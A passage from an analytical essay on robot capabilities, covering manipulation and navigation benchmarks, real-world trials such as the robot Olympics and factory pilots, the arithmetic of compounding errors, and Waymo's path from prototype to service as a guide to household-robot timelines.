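This fragility is a good reason to ignore the saturation of LIBERO and SimplerEnv. It weakens the evidence for a speed-up less, because that evidence comes mainly from RoboTwin 2.0 and RoboDojo. The tiny model that nearly matched the record on LIBERO scored about 60% on RoboTwin, where the best published result is 96%, so the shortcut doesn't work there. Jiang and colleagues found that nearly three quarters of record claims on RoboTwin were provably significant.

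RoboDojo came out after their audit. It partly protects against tuning to the test, since a policy must also pass a check on hidden layouts before its result counts as verified, and its developers must release the trained model. But most teams still train on RoboDojo's own demonstrations, so its scores measure how well a policy does after practising on similar tasks in the same simulator. A household robot would often have to manage without such practice.

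### Why open-ended tasks and untidy scenes are hardest

Different parts of RoboDojo are hard for policies and for people. For each category, the table compares the experts using virtual reality with the best policy when the benchmark came out.

| Kind of task | Experts' success rate | Best policy's success rate, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 88% | 9% |
| Open | 80% | 2% |
| Memory | 74% | 12% |
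| Long-horizon | 74% | 15% |
| Precision | 64% | 12% |

Open tasks are by far the hardest for policies, even though they are among the easiest for people. In one of them, the robot only has to pick up a named object. The training data includes many grasps, but always as part of some other task. A person can apply a skill they already have to a new request, but a policy trained on demonstrations has learned which movements go with which familiar scenes and instructions. An unfamiliar goal doesn't reliably lead it to the right movements.

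In the LIBERO-Plus experiments, for example, Fei and colleagues took the task "pick up the alphabet soup" and changed the request to tomato sauce, which was in the same scene. Success fell almost to zero, and the policies still tended to go for the soup. To do an Open task, a policy has to work out what the person wants, find the relevant object, choose a skill and carry it out in a new context. A mistake at any step is enough to fail.

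Randomizing the scene makes a task harder even when the goal is familiar. Yang and colleagues compared 69 pairs of the same task with and without randomization, and the randomized version was harder in every pair. The median difference in difficulty was 424 points on RoboTwin, enough to lower an expected score of 50% to 8%, and 256 points on RoboDojo, enough to lower it to 19%.

One reason is that policies memorize where objects were in training. In the LIBERO-Plus tests, several of them performed fairly well when extra objects appeared on the table but much worse when the target itself moved. Another reason is that policies are bad at detecting their own errors. A cluttered scene makes it harder to judge where an object is, so the gripper arrives slightly off target, in a position that wasn't in the demonstrations. A person would look again and adjust. In RoboDojo's key task, many policies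 failed to line up the key or pass it to the other arm, then made the inserting motion anyway.

More varied training data helps with this problem. In the RoboTwin experiments, Chen and colleagues taught a real robot four tasks from ten demonstrations each on a tidy table. The robot then succeeded 9% of the time on cluttered tables with unfamiliar backgrounds. Adding 1,000 simulated demonstrations from randomized scenes raised this to 42%. A protocol with more training data presumably also explains why the best published score on RoboTwin's randomized tasks is 96% in Jiang and colleagues' list but only 76% in Yang and colleagues' data. Randomized scenes may therefore become manageable fairly soon.

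It is less obvious how more demonstrations would solve open-ended tasks, because nobody can record every request a person might make. LLM agents do relatively well on open-ended tasks, but worse on tasks that need precision or many steps. The median Open task has a difficulty of 2782, above the 2758 that a policy needs to saturate the whole benchmark. Saturation allows the best policy to score below 50% on a tenth of RoboDojo's 54 test cases, or about five, and five of the eight Open tasks are hard enough to fall in that tenth. A policy could therefore saturate RoboDojo in 2027 and still fail more often than not at most of its open-ended tasks.

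## How robots perform outside the laboratory

Tests on real robots are slow and expensive because someone has to clean up after mistakes such as a dropped egg, whereas software can reset a simulation. Most published results come from companies describing their own machines. Rivière and Denain gathered the public evidence on eleven industrial and household tasks up to February 2026. They also covered navigation, where robots are further ahead.

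### Eleven tasks, from warehouses to kitchens

For each task they considered whichever robot did it best, humanoid or not. They looked at its reliability, its speed compared with a person's, its cost, and whether its skill transferred to new objects and places. They then put the task in one of five stages:

- Early research: robots have shown only fragments of the task.
- Significant limits in the lab: robots have some of the skills, but under severe constraints.
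- Validated in the lab: robots have most of the skills and are reasonably reliable in controlled conditions.
- Pilot deployment: robots do the task for real, in a few places or with a limited scope.
- Production deployment: businesses use the robots commercially, and the robots have proved their economic value.

| Task | Stage | Reliability | Speed | Transfer shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place varied warehouse items | Production | Over 99% | Close to a person's | Many kinds of item, in a space designed for the robot |
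| Sort packages on a conveyor belt | Validated in the lab | 95% over one hour | 4 times slower | None |
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in the lab | DYNA: 99.4% on napkins over 24 hours. Physical Intelligence: 95% on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans | DYNA: about 60% of a person's speed. Physical Intelligence: 5 to 20 times slower | New garments and new homes |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in the lab | Often fails on the first try | Slow, with footage sped up as much as 10 times | New homes |
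| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits | No figure | From 40% slower to more than 4 times slower | New homes, for some of the work |
| Insert small objects precisely | Significant limits | 83% for lacing a shoe, often lower or unclear elsewhere | 3 to 5 times slower | None |
| Connect cables inside a computer | Significant limits | 100% with four rigid plugs, outside a case | 27 seconds per plug | None |
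| Take out the trash | Significant limits | No figure | About 10 times slower | Unclear |
| Water plants | Significant limits | Spills water and wets the leaves | Within 2 times a person's | None |
| Cook simple meals | Early research | Unclear | 2.5 times slower for a sandwich | None |
| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research | Fragments only | No figure | None |

Only warehouse picking had reached production, and no other task had reached the pilot stage. The main example is Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that takes items from storage pods and stows them in compartments. It adjusts its grip, so it can handle both a book and a bag of Skittles, and it calls for a person when it can't manage an item. Amazon keeps people out of the area where Vulcan works, and the arm can move only a short way up, down or sideways. Amazon has more than a million other robots, but most have little autonomy.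 The reliability figure comes from interviews with roboticists rather than a published trial.

A task's stage depends heavily on how broadly the task is defined. DYNA's robots already fold towels for paying customers, but laundry counts as "validated in the lab" because the task also includes trousers, sweaters and sheets. The battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs, and says they match a person's speed with 99% reliability, even though the cables twist and sag. Connecting cables still ranks lower than laundry because Rivière and Denain asked for three types of cable inside a cramped computer case. Under narrower definitions, both tasks would look nearly solved. The broader definitions are more useful for judging human-level physical interaction, since an adult who can plug in one cable can usually plug in another.

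Robots are still far from meeting the standards for the two tasks at the bottom of the table. A robot at Berkeley can hold the planks of a simple shelf in position, but a person drives all the screws. The cooking robot Zippy grills meat for professional chefs, who peel and cut the ingredients first. The standard for cooking requires a robot that has learned to make spaghetti bolognese to learn carbonara from fewer than ten demonstrations. No general-purpose robot had tried to make pasta or a salad.

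Robots can partly make up for being slow by working longer hours. In a 20-hour day, a robot three times slower than a person does almost seven hours of a person's work, but one ten times slower does only two.

Fewer robots could work in unfamiliar settings than could work quickly. The best evidence that a robot can handle new settings came from tidying bedrooms. Physical Intelligence trained its π0.5 model on data from about 104 homes, and in new homes it did nearly as well as a model trained in the new homes themselves, so unfamiliar rooms were not its main problem. Unfamiliar arrangements of the same object can be harder. Google DeepMind's shoe-lacing robot succeeded 70% of the time on an easy version of the task after 2,000 demonstrations, but only 40% on a messy version after 3,000.

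### The robot Olympics

Holson set his household challenges in September 2025, after the World Humanoid Robot Games disappointed him. He wrote in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* that people want robots to do chores. He thought existing methods happened to suit basic laundry folding unusually well, but he expected general-purpose robots to need new techniques. According to Scientific American, he demonstrated the tasks himself.

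The tasks formed five events: getting through doors, laundry, using tools, fingertip work, and jobs involving water or grease. Each event had a bronze, a silver and a gold medal. Physical Intelligence tried the tasks three months later and described the results in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025). The company trained its latest model, based on π0.6, further on each task, in most cases with less than nine hours of data.

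The company's robots won gold in three events by going through a self-closing door, using a key and washing a greasy pan. They missed the other two golds because their gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and couldn't peel an orange without a metal tool, which the rules didn't allow. Some people credit the company with 11 of the 15 tasks and others with ten, probably because they disagree about whether to count the orange.

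The robots' average success rate was 52%, but counting partial progress, they got 72% of the way through a task on average. Physical Intelligence also gave the same further training to a standard vision-language model that had no earlier training on robot data. That model never completed a task and got only 9% of the way on average. A few hours of data were enough only because the company had already collected a great deal of data from other tasks.

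Holson had expected some tasks, such as turning a sock inside out, to need many-fingered hands and a sense of force. He admits in a comment quoted in *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* that two-fingered grippers were enough.

However, the Olympics did not test whether the robot's skills transfer to new situations. Rivière and Denain noticed that the robot turned the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned those particular locks. The Olympics did not test reliability either, since one uncut video is enough to win a medal. To its credit, Physical Intelligence also published its 52% success rate, which is more useful than its medals.

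The harder list of January 2026, in Benjie Holson's *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics: Part II*, also has fifteen tasks:

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eggs | Catch a thrown egg | Fry an egg and slide it onto a plate | Separate the yolk using the shell |
| Tools | Clean up a large ketchup spill | Hammer in a nail | Wind and throw a yo-yo |
| Bedroom | Make a bed | Put on a fitted sheet | Put on a duvet cover |
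| Fingertips | Open a granola bar | Turn to page 67 of a paperback while holding it | Deal, pick up and sort a poker hand |
| Full body | Carry a coffee table through a door with a person | Take out the trash | Get into a car and buckle up |

Ketchup was added to the task because readers suspected that some robots had only waved a sponge around. The robot now has to leave no residue.

Holson lets robots take ten times as long as a person, so a robot has 46 minutes for the duvet cover. The extra time doesn't help with a thrown egg or a yo-yo, because the robot has to keep up with the moving object. A slow policy that did well on the first list could therefore fail these tasks.

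The lack of any known solution by the end of August is only weak evidence that progress has slowed. It may mean that the new tasks are much harder, but companies don't have to enter, and a robot maker with paying customers may have better uses for its engineers' time.

### Newer results from factories and homes

On November 10, 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test of its vision-language-action model Gemini Robotics 2.5 at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany. Apptronik's humanoid robot, Apollo 2, took metal brackets from bulk bins in the order the production line needed them and put them into a sorted container. Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands while a second model kept track of the job. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports a success rate of 96%.

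DeepMind supplied that figure itself. As 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out, it didn't disclose the number of attempts, how long the test lasted or how fast the line was moving. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 99%, whereas 960 successes in 1,000 attempts would narrow the range to about 95% to 97%.

Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, says in 科创板日报's *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (2026) that the model improved markedly after a few weeks of further training, and that its performance dropped only slightly on the real production line. This kind of transfer is encouraging for factories, which can spend a few weeks on preparation, but it isn't evidence that the robot could sort parts it had never seen.

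DeepMind also tested the model on more than 200 tasks in its laboratory, and 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports some of the results. Compared with the earlier model, the success rate rose from 0% to 93% for closing the lid of a toolbox, from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging mug and putting it on the table, and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. These are large gains, but a robot that fails at sweeping nearly half the time isn't ready to clean a house.

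The model's predecessor, Gemini Robotics 2, did much better at some tasks than others. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that an Apollo robot with five-fingered hands succeeded 92% of the time at unscrewing a light bulb but only 36% of the time at screwing one in, which requires first lining the bulb up with the socket. The same robot tied a trash bag in 44% of attempts.

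Physical Intelligence has tested its models in other companies' workplaces. In February 2026, RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* reported that a Weave Robotics laundry robot running π0.6 worked without human help 92% of the time at a commercial cleaner's. Ultra's robot, using the same model, packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse. Physical Intelligence quotes Ultra praising the new model partly because it meant "less fatigue for our remote intervention team". The robots were doing useful work, but with people ready to take over. The companies measured the results themselves, and Ultra got better results when the model's early training included Ultra's own data, so the trials did not test how the robots handle an unfamiliar job.

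The best result in unfamiliar homes is still the 56% that Figure's humanoids achieved. The trial did test how well the robots' skills carried over to new places, but the results came from Figure rather than an outside tester.

Unfamiliar tasks are a harder test, and π0.7 is Physical Intelligence's main attempt at them. *pi models*, a set of notes on the company's models, gives figures, apparently for π0.7, that are often above 90% on tasks from its training and 60% to 80% on new tasks or with new robots. If these are right, π0.7 is a big advance on a policy that needs hours of data for every chore. But the notes also warn that it is very hard to tell what is new to a model with such varied training data, the same problem as with the sweet potato in the air fryer.

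### Comparing robots fairly

These percentages can't be compared directly, because each company picks its own tasks, objects and definition of success. RoboArena, a community-run service, is an attempt to fix this. Laboratories submit policies, volunteers test them in pairs on real robots, and each comparison adjusts the policies' Elo ratings.

*How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* argues that tournaments suit robotics well. Running a real robot is expensive, and a tournament can rank many policies with relatively few runs. Volunteers also make different requests, which makes it hard for a team to tune its policy to the test, a protection that almost all company demonstrations lack.

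*What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams volunteered to assess policies but often didn't finish the evaluations assigned to them. If a team can choose which comparisons to complete, it can skew the ranking.

Even an accurate ranking of robot policies would not show how close robots are to people. Suppose one policy succeeds at 20% of tasks and another at 5%. If their results on each task are independent, the better policy succeeds alone on 19% of tasks (0.20 × 0.95) and the worse one on 4% (0.05 × 0.80). The better policy therefore wins about 83% of the comparisons in which exactly one of them succeeds, a lead of roughly 270 rating points, even though it fails four times out of five. A fixed set of tasks that people also attempt, such as RoboDojo's real-world tasks, is more useful for forecasting.

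### How small errors add up

Household chores consist of many steps, and a robot usually has to get all of them right. If a chore has $n$ steps and the robot succeeds at each with probability $p$, independently of the others, its chance of finishing is

$$P = p^n.$$

At 95% per step, a robot finishes a ten-step chore 60% of the time, because $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. At 99% per step it finishes 90% of the time. Longer chores are much less forgiving:

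| Success on each step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 4% | Under 0.01% |
| 95% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

To finish a ten-step chore 95% of the time, the standard in the Manifold bet, a robot needs to succeed at each step about 99.5% of the time. This is one reason robots can look capable in short videos and still be of little use in a home.

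The same calculation makes Physical Intelligence's Olympic result of 52% look better. If a typical task had ten equally hard steps, its robots got each one right about 94% of the time. On average, such a robot would get 71% of the way through a task before its first failure, close to the 72% the company reported. Other patterns of failure could produce similar numbers, so the match doesn't prove that errors were spread evenly.

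A factory robot has the same problem. If DeepMind's 96% success rate is per bracket, Apollo 2 would fill a ten-bracket container without an error only about two thirds of the time.

The formula treats every step as independent, but some homes will be harder than others. A robot might succeed at 99% of steps in half of all homes and 91% in the other half. Its average would still be 95%, but it would finish ten-step chores 90% of the time in the first group and 39% in the second. The overall rate would be about 65%, slightly better than the formula predicts, but owners in the second group would probably return the robot.

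### Recovering from errors

People make small mistakes all the time and hardly notice, because they fix them. A person who misses a cup handle just reaches again. If a robot notices and corrects a fraction $r$ of its failed steps, its effective success rate on each step becomes

$$q = p + (1-p)\,r.$$

The robot that succeeds at 95% of steps finishes a ten-step chore 60% of the time. If it can correct half of its failures, $q$ rises to 97.5% and it finishes 78% of the time. If it can correct four fifths of them, $q$ is 99% and it finishes 90% of the time. Correcting nine tenths raises the completion rate to 95%. Learning to recover could therefore help as much as cutting first-time errors by a factor of five or ten.

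Some robots can already recognize and correct problems to a degree. Skild AI's robot straightens misaligned earphones before pushing them into their case, and Figure's humanoid sometimes struggled during an hour of sorting packages but never failed for long. But Jonathan Roberts, a robotics professor at Queensland University of Technology, considers recognizing that something has gone wrong and working out what to do next the hardest part of the job for a robot. If a package shifts or a cable lies at an odd angle, the robot may face a situation that its demonstrations didn't cover. If it tries the same movement again, it often fails for the same reason.

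One solution is to collect examples of recovery on purpose. Amin and colleagues at Physical Intelligence trained a policy on demonstrations, its own attempts, and corrections from experts who took over by teleoperation. On some of the hardest tasks, this roughly halved the failure rate and more than doubled the amount of work the robot completed. For a robot that finishes 60% of its chores, halving the failures would mean finishing 80%. If each chore had ten equally reliable steps, that would be equivalent to raising the success rate of each step from 95% to nearly 98%. The method still needs people to judge the attempts, correct the robot and reset the scene.

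Better training can't teach a robot to recover from every error, because some, such as breaking an egg, can't be undone. If half of a robot's errors do permanent damage, $r$ can't exceed 50%, and the robot in the example can finish at most 78% of its ten-step chores unless it makes fewer errors.

When a robot can't recover from a mistake, a person can take over. A laundry robot that works alone 92% of the time needs about 38 minutes of help in an eight-hour shift, so one remote operator could look after several. Vulcan's calls for help work similarly. Human help lets companies deploy robots well before they are dependable, so the number of robots in use is a poor guide to how well they work alone.

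## What navigation shows

Robots navigate better than they handle objects, and companies already sell services that depend on navigation. Navigation therefore gives some evidence about whether success in simulation carries over to real robots, and about how long it takes to turn a working robot into a product.

### How researchers test navigation

In an object-search test, a simulated robot has to find an object, such as a chair, in a building it has never seen. *Hierarchical Fast-Slow ReAct Agent for Zero-Shot Object-Goal Navigation* (2026) describes two standard versions, both of which use photorealistic scans of real buildings. HM3D has 2,000 trials in 20 buildings and six kinds of object, such as beds and toilets. MP3D has 21 kinds of object, including cushions and towels, and larger buildings. The robot succeeds if it stops within a metre of the right kind of object, at a spot from which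 the object is visible.

In an instruction-following test, the robot gets directions such as "cross the lobby, leave through the glass door and turn right". The two main benchmarks are R2R-CE and RxR-CE. On R2R-CE, a robot succeeds if it stops within three metres of the goal, according to *Robostral Navigate* (2026), a report on a navigation model from the AI company Mistral. According to *SC²-WM* (2026), R2R-CE's simulated robot is only 20 centimetres wide and can slide along anything it hits, while RxR-CE has a wider robot that can't slide, and directions in English, Hindi and Telugu.

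A success rate ignores detours, so researchers also report success weighted by path length (SPL). Over $N$ trials,

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\frac{l_i}{\max(p_i,\,l_i)},$$

where $S_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $l_i$ is the length of the shortest path, and $p_i$ is the length of the path the robot took. If the shortest path is 10 metres and the robot takes 15, a successful trial scores 10/15, or about 0.67. A failed trial scores 0 however direct the route was. The maximum in the denominator prevents a score above 1 when the robot stops slightly short of the goal.

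SPL makes more sense for following directions than for searching. The shortest path to an object is a fair standard only if the robot already knows where the object is, so *StopWatch* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) leaves SPL out of its main results. *LightNav-0* (2026) reports a success rate of 68.5% and an SPL of 62.8% on R2R-CE, where the robot follows directions, so successful trials scored 0.92 on average (62.8/68.5). On a version of HM3D, where the robot searches for objects, the figures were 77.2% and 41.5%, for an average of 0.54. The model looks much less efficient when it has to search, but a person who didn't know where the object was would also try a few wrong rooms.

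### The best scores

Robots come closest to people at following directions. *NavGPT-3* (Zhou, Hong and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model, which plans the route, with a faster policy that can carry it out. The system succeeded in 90.43% of trials on the RxR-CE benchmark, compared with 90.4% for people following the same directions. It took 82 seconds per trial, while people took about three minutes. Since people failed nearly one time in ten, some of the directions are presumably hard for anyone to follow.

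Progress has been fast. *X-Nav Technical Report* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) notes that the best models rose from 37% to above 70% on R2R-CE within two years. Object search is harder, especially when the model wasn't trained to find that kind of object.

| Test | Highest success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Directions, RxR-CE | 90.4% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Directions, R2R-CE | 81.5% | Zhou and colleagues |
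| Object search, HM3D, six kinds | 83.0% | Liu and colleagues |
| Object search, MP3D, 21 kinds | 53.3% | *LightNav-0* |
| Object search, HM3D, unfamiliar kinds | 53.9% (69.6% with corrected labels) | Liu and colleagues |

*GLAM* (2026) reports 86.9% on the six-object test, but only on half of the trials, so the table leaves it out.

Some failures in object search come from errors in the test. Liu and colleagues found that a robot could stop at a couch and fail because the label said "sofa". Other objects had the wrong label or none. The researchers merged the synonyms and removed about a quarter of the trials with unfamiliar objects. They had generated training data with a program that explores systematically until the goal comes into view. That program succeeded in 72% of trials under the official rules and 96% under the corrected ones. A robot that scores in the fifties on the official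 test is therefore better at finding objects than its score suggests.

The robots' main weakness was failing to stop at the goal. In the same experiments, an ordinary policy came within 25 centimetres of an unfamiliar kind of object in 76% of trials but succeeded in only 52%, mostly because it went past the object. When Liu and colleagues gave the policy a list of the objects in view and the distance to the goal at each step, it succeeded in 89%. They attribute the failures to the training demonstrations, each of which gives many examples of how to search but only one of when to stop. Small or thin things, such as bottles and hangers, are the hardest to recognize, and people often ask someone to fetch them.

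### Whether the scores hold on real robots

Huang and colleagues at the robot maker AgiBot list what the instruction-following benchmarks leave out. A trial covers 10 to 15 metres inside one building. The camera stays at a fixed height, the robot moves exactly as commanded, and nothing else in the building moves. On a walking humanoid, the camera sways, a step may not land where planned, and people get in the way.

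Success rates drop in real trials, though the size of the drop varies a lot. *NavRSI* (2026) reports a test in which a Unitree G1 humanoid attempted 25 instructions four times each. The NavRSI system succeeded in 48% of attempts, and NavGPT-3, which had matched people on RxR-CE, succeeded in 36%. The comparison with the benchmark is rough, because a rival team ran the test and used different instructions. But NavGPT-3's fall from 90% to 36% is too large to blame on the choice of instructions alone.

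*Embodied-Navigator* (2026) found a much smaller gap for an older model, StreamVLN. StreamVLN succeeded in 49% of real trials in meeting rooms, laboratories, halls and outdoors, compared with 57% on R2R-CE, even though the real robot had to stop within 1.5 metres of the target. The best system in those real trials reached 60%.

Robots navigate far better when they don't have to interpret words or recognize objects. In *CeDR-Nav* (2026), wheeled, four-legged and humanoid robots reached a given point in all 80 trials, including ten in which a pedestrian suddenly stepped into the way. The true success rate in those conditions is therefore probably above 96%. Real robots are thus good at moving around obstacles to a known point, but they are much less reliable at working out where to go and noticing when they have arrived.

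The longest walk in these reports took AgiBot's humanoid from an office lobby to a convenience store in the next building. The robot covered 96.6 metres without a map in 3 minutes 24 seconds, including a 24-second wait for a car and pedestrians to cross. Excluding the wait, it averaged about 0.54 metres a second, well under half of normal walking speed. On a second run it got past a cart, a sweeping robot and some traffic cones. The demonstration is impressive, but two successful runs on one route are weak evidence of how often the robot would fail.

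### Why navigation came first

Rivière and Denain rated three navigation tasks on the scale they used for factory and household work. Underwater inspection had reached production, and food delivery and indoor transport were in pilots. Of their eleven manipulation tasks, only warehouse picking had reached at least the pilot stage.

The underwater example is Hydrus, a $45,000 robot that films pipes and cables at depths of up to 300 metres. This work would otherwise need divers or a remotely operated vehicle. Nobody has published Hydrus's success rate. Rivière and Denain infer that underwater robots are well over 99% reliable because several organizations have used them commercially for years. That seems plausible, although customers might accept some failed trips if the alternative is sending a diver.

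Robot food delivery is more limited. Uber Eats uses wheeled robots in parts of Japan, Just Eat uses four-legged ones in the UK, and drones deliver in a few American towns and cities. All of them stay within small zones. The wheeled robots travel at about 7 kilometres an hour and occasionally get stuck, sometimes in the middle of the road.

The indoor transport task was to take a person to any destination in a large, multi-storey building. No single robot had done all of this. Driverless wheelchairs carry passengers between floors at Narita Airport, possibly on fixed routes, and Aethon's robots navigate hospitals at under 3 kilometres an hour. Most such robots work in buildings already mapped for them, and hardly anyone has tested them in unfamiliar ones.

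Navigation came first mainly because it tolerates larger errors. A robot 50 centimetres wide has 15 centimetres to spare on each side in an 80-centimetre doorway, so it gets through even if it is 10 centimetres off. A gripper that opens to 10 centimetres around a 7-centimetre glass has only 1.5 centimetres on each side, so the same error drives a finger into the glass. The robot in the doorway can also look again and steer back towards the middle, but one that has knocked over a glass has a different and harder job.

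This advantage shrinks when a robot has to do something useful on arrival, because a robot that stops two metres from a sink can't reach the dishes. Huang and colleagues scanned an office lobby and trained their model on a digital copy of it. Examples of how to recover from mistakes raised the share of simulated trials that ended within three metres of the goal, R2R-CE's standard for success, from 40% to 80%. They also cut the share that ended in a lasting collision from 52% to 3%. But the share that ended within one metre of the goal fell from 28% to 20%.

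### Legs, stairs and clutter

Legged robots can already cross some very difficult ground. According to Contrary Research, a team led by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory won a round of an underground search contest in 2020 with 11 walking, wheeled and flying robots, which had no maps or GPS. Rivière and Denain describe a Unitree humanoid that walked in snow for several hours at −47°C. But even the best four-legged robots run for only about two hours on a battery, while wheeled ones last 10 to 20 hours.

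In many homes, a robot would need to handle stairs. About 65% of the HM3D buildings and 73% of the MP3D ones have more than one floor, according to *LERR-Nav* (2026). But a simulated robot that moves exactly as commanded doesn't have to keep its balance on the stairs or carry a laundry basket up them. Good benchmark scores in these buildings are evidence that software can find its way between floors, but almost no evidence about whether a real robot would fall.

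Robots can have trouble even on a flat floor. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026) describes running the same software on two robots. Spot, a four-legged robot, could cross carpet and small changes in floor height that stopped the smaller, wheeled TurtleBot, but its long body made it hard to move between desks. The planning software returned no route where Spot had to turn around with as little as 20 millimetres to spare, whereas a person would turn sideways or push a chair out of the way.

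Cluttered homes remain hard partly because getting through them can require manipulation. A robot may have to push a chair aside, open a door, lift a toy off the stairs or step over a cable before it can go any further. The clutter also moves from day to day, so yesterday's map is partly wrong, and benchmarks that use scanned buildings don't test for this. Some newer tests are stricter about collisions. *ABot-N1* (2026) introduces one in which an indoor trial fails after a single collision, which is much closer to what a family would want than a test that lets the robot slide along the wall.

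In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks was still waiting for a laboratory robot that could get around just about any US home. The evidence here suggests that this requires several abilities that robots have shown separately but that nobody has yet combined reliably.

### What happened with driverless cars

Driverless cars are the most useful precedent, because engineers had impressive prototypes long before the public could ride in them. In the interview with Scientific American, Holson says that Waymo, which began as Google's project, was driving on roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024, 15 years later. The gap was 11 years in Phoenix, where Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020.

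Cruise, owned by General Motors, was the first company to offer a regular service in the centre of a major US city. Brooks recounts that one of its cars dragged a person whom another car had just hit, and that Cruise wasn't entirely open about its safety problems. General Motors suspended the service in late 2023 and shut down Cruise's operation a year later.

Waymo's cars now seem safer than human drivers on the roads they use. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). The company did the analysis itself, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also calls the early safety records of autonomous vehicles promising. It says that robots generally struggle in unstructured places,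 and names these vehicles as an exception.

Yet Waymo still has trouble with unusual situations. On December 20, 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests piled up, and stopped cars blocked intersections until Waymo paused the service. Brooks concludes that the company didn't have enough people on duty. He also notes that Waymo pays gig workers about $20 for small jobs the cars can't do themselves, such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

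Waymo's driverless cars had trouble on freeways in 2026. According to Fortune, several entered a construction closure, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. On November 11 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and the company then paused freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. By the end of the month Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, as Carscoops reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026). The cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

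### Whether household robots will take as long

Physical Intelligence's π0.5 tidied rooms in unfamiliar homes in 2025, which is arguably as good a starting point as Google's first road tests. If household robots then take as long as Waymo did, 11 to 15 years, a similarly limited service would arrive in roughly 2036 to 2040. Counting from Google's RT-2 in 2023 gives 2034 to 2038. Both ranges are later than the Metaculus median of 2032 for a reliable household robot. Even then, most people still couldn't buy the service, because it would be at the stage Waymo's was in its first cities.

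Comparisons with driving suggest a long wait for capable household robots. Waymo's recent problems came from closures and power cuts, which are rare on any one street but certain to happen somewhere, and homes have at least as many unusual situations. Homes also lack the lanes, signs and common rules that roads have, and every family stores its pans differently. A household robot has to handle objects all day, while a car has to avoid touching them. Remote helpers can make up for a robot's weaknesses, as they do for Waymo, but the blackout showed that a whole fleet can need help at once.

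On the other hand, today's robots start with much better models than the cars of 2009, as Levine argues, and most of their mistakes do less harm. A wheeled robot that stops in a hallway because its software is unsure gets in people's way, but a car that does the same on a road can block an ambulance. Companies can therefore sell a home robot before it can handle everything. The cleaning robots from Brooks's former company, for example, get around real homes despite knowing very little about them. But this argument has limits, since these robots still can't do the dishes after years of vacuuming.

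The stakes depend on the robot's body. Holson favours arms on a wheeled base for safety. He thinks makers of walking humanoids hope their robots will be valuable enough for society to accept the danger, as it does with bicycles and cars. Cars had to be very useful to gain that acceptance, and the case for accepting a humanoid that folds towels slowly is much weaker.

I think Waymo's progress is a good guide to how long we will wait for a robot that can be left alone in almost any home, but it doesn't help much in predicting when the first home robots will be sold. A wheeled robot that collects laundry on one floor and calls a person when it gets stuck could be on sale years before 2036, much as Waymo sold rides in Phoenix long before it reached eleven cities.

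## What comparisons with children show

Waymo's history suggests how long a machine may need to get from prototype to product. Child development can suggest which physical skills come early and how much practice they take. Almost everyone learns to walk, carry things and fasten buttons by about age five, and psychologists have documented the order of these skills in detail. Comparing robots with children can also show progress in a robot that still fails most adult tasks.

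Researchers sometimes ask when a robot will do a single task, such as building with LEGO, as well as a five-year-old. Other times they match a whole ability, such as dexterity or a grasp of basic physics, to a child's age. They also compare how children and robots learn.

### Building with LEGO

In December 2024, the median forecast for Metaculus' *When will there be machine-kindergartner parity in LEGO construction?* was September 2026, from 214 forecasters. By October 2025, the forecast date had slipped six months, to March 2027, and 219 people had made a forecast, about four times as many as for the question about a household robot.

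March 2027 looks too early even as a summary of the crowd's own views. The middle half of the probability ran from April 2025 to January 2030. In October 2025, then, a quarter of the probability was on dates that had already passed, although the question was still open. Some forecasters had presumably not come back to update. Without that quarter, the median moves to the point where the original probability reaches

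$$25\% + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 75\% = 62.5\%.$$

That is halfway between March 2027 and January 2030, or about August 2028.

Larger sets require much greater reliability. To have a 90% chance of finishing a 50-piece set without a lasting mistake, a builder can make at most about one such mistake per 475 pieces on average. For a 5,000-piece set, the limit is about one in 47,000. In a thinly traded Manifold market, displayed on Mantic, traders gave a 57% chance that by the end of 2029 a humanoid would unbox a new set of at least 5,000 pieces, read the manual and build the model in one attempt. Few kindergartners could do this, so a robot might match them well before it met the market's terms.

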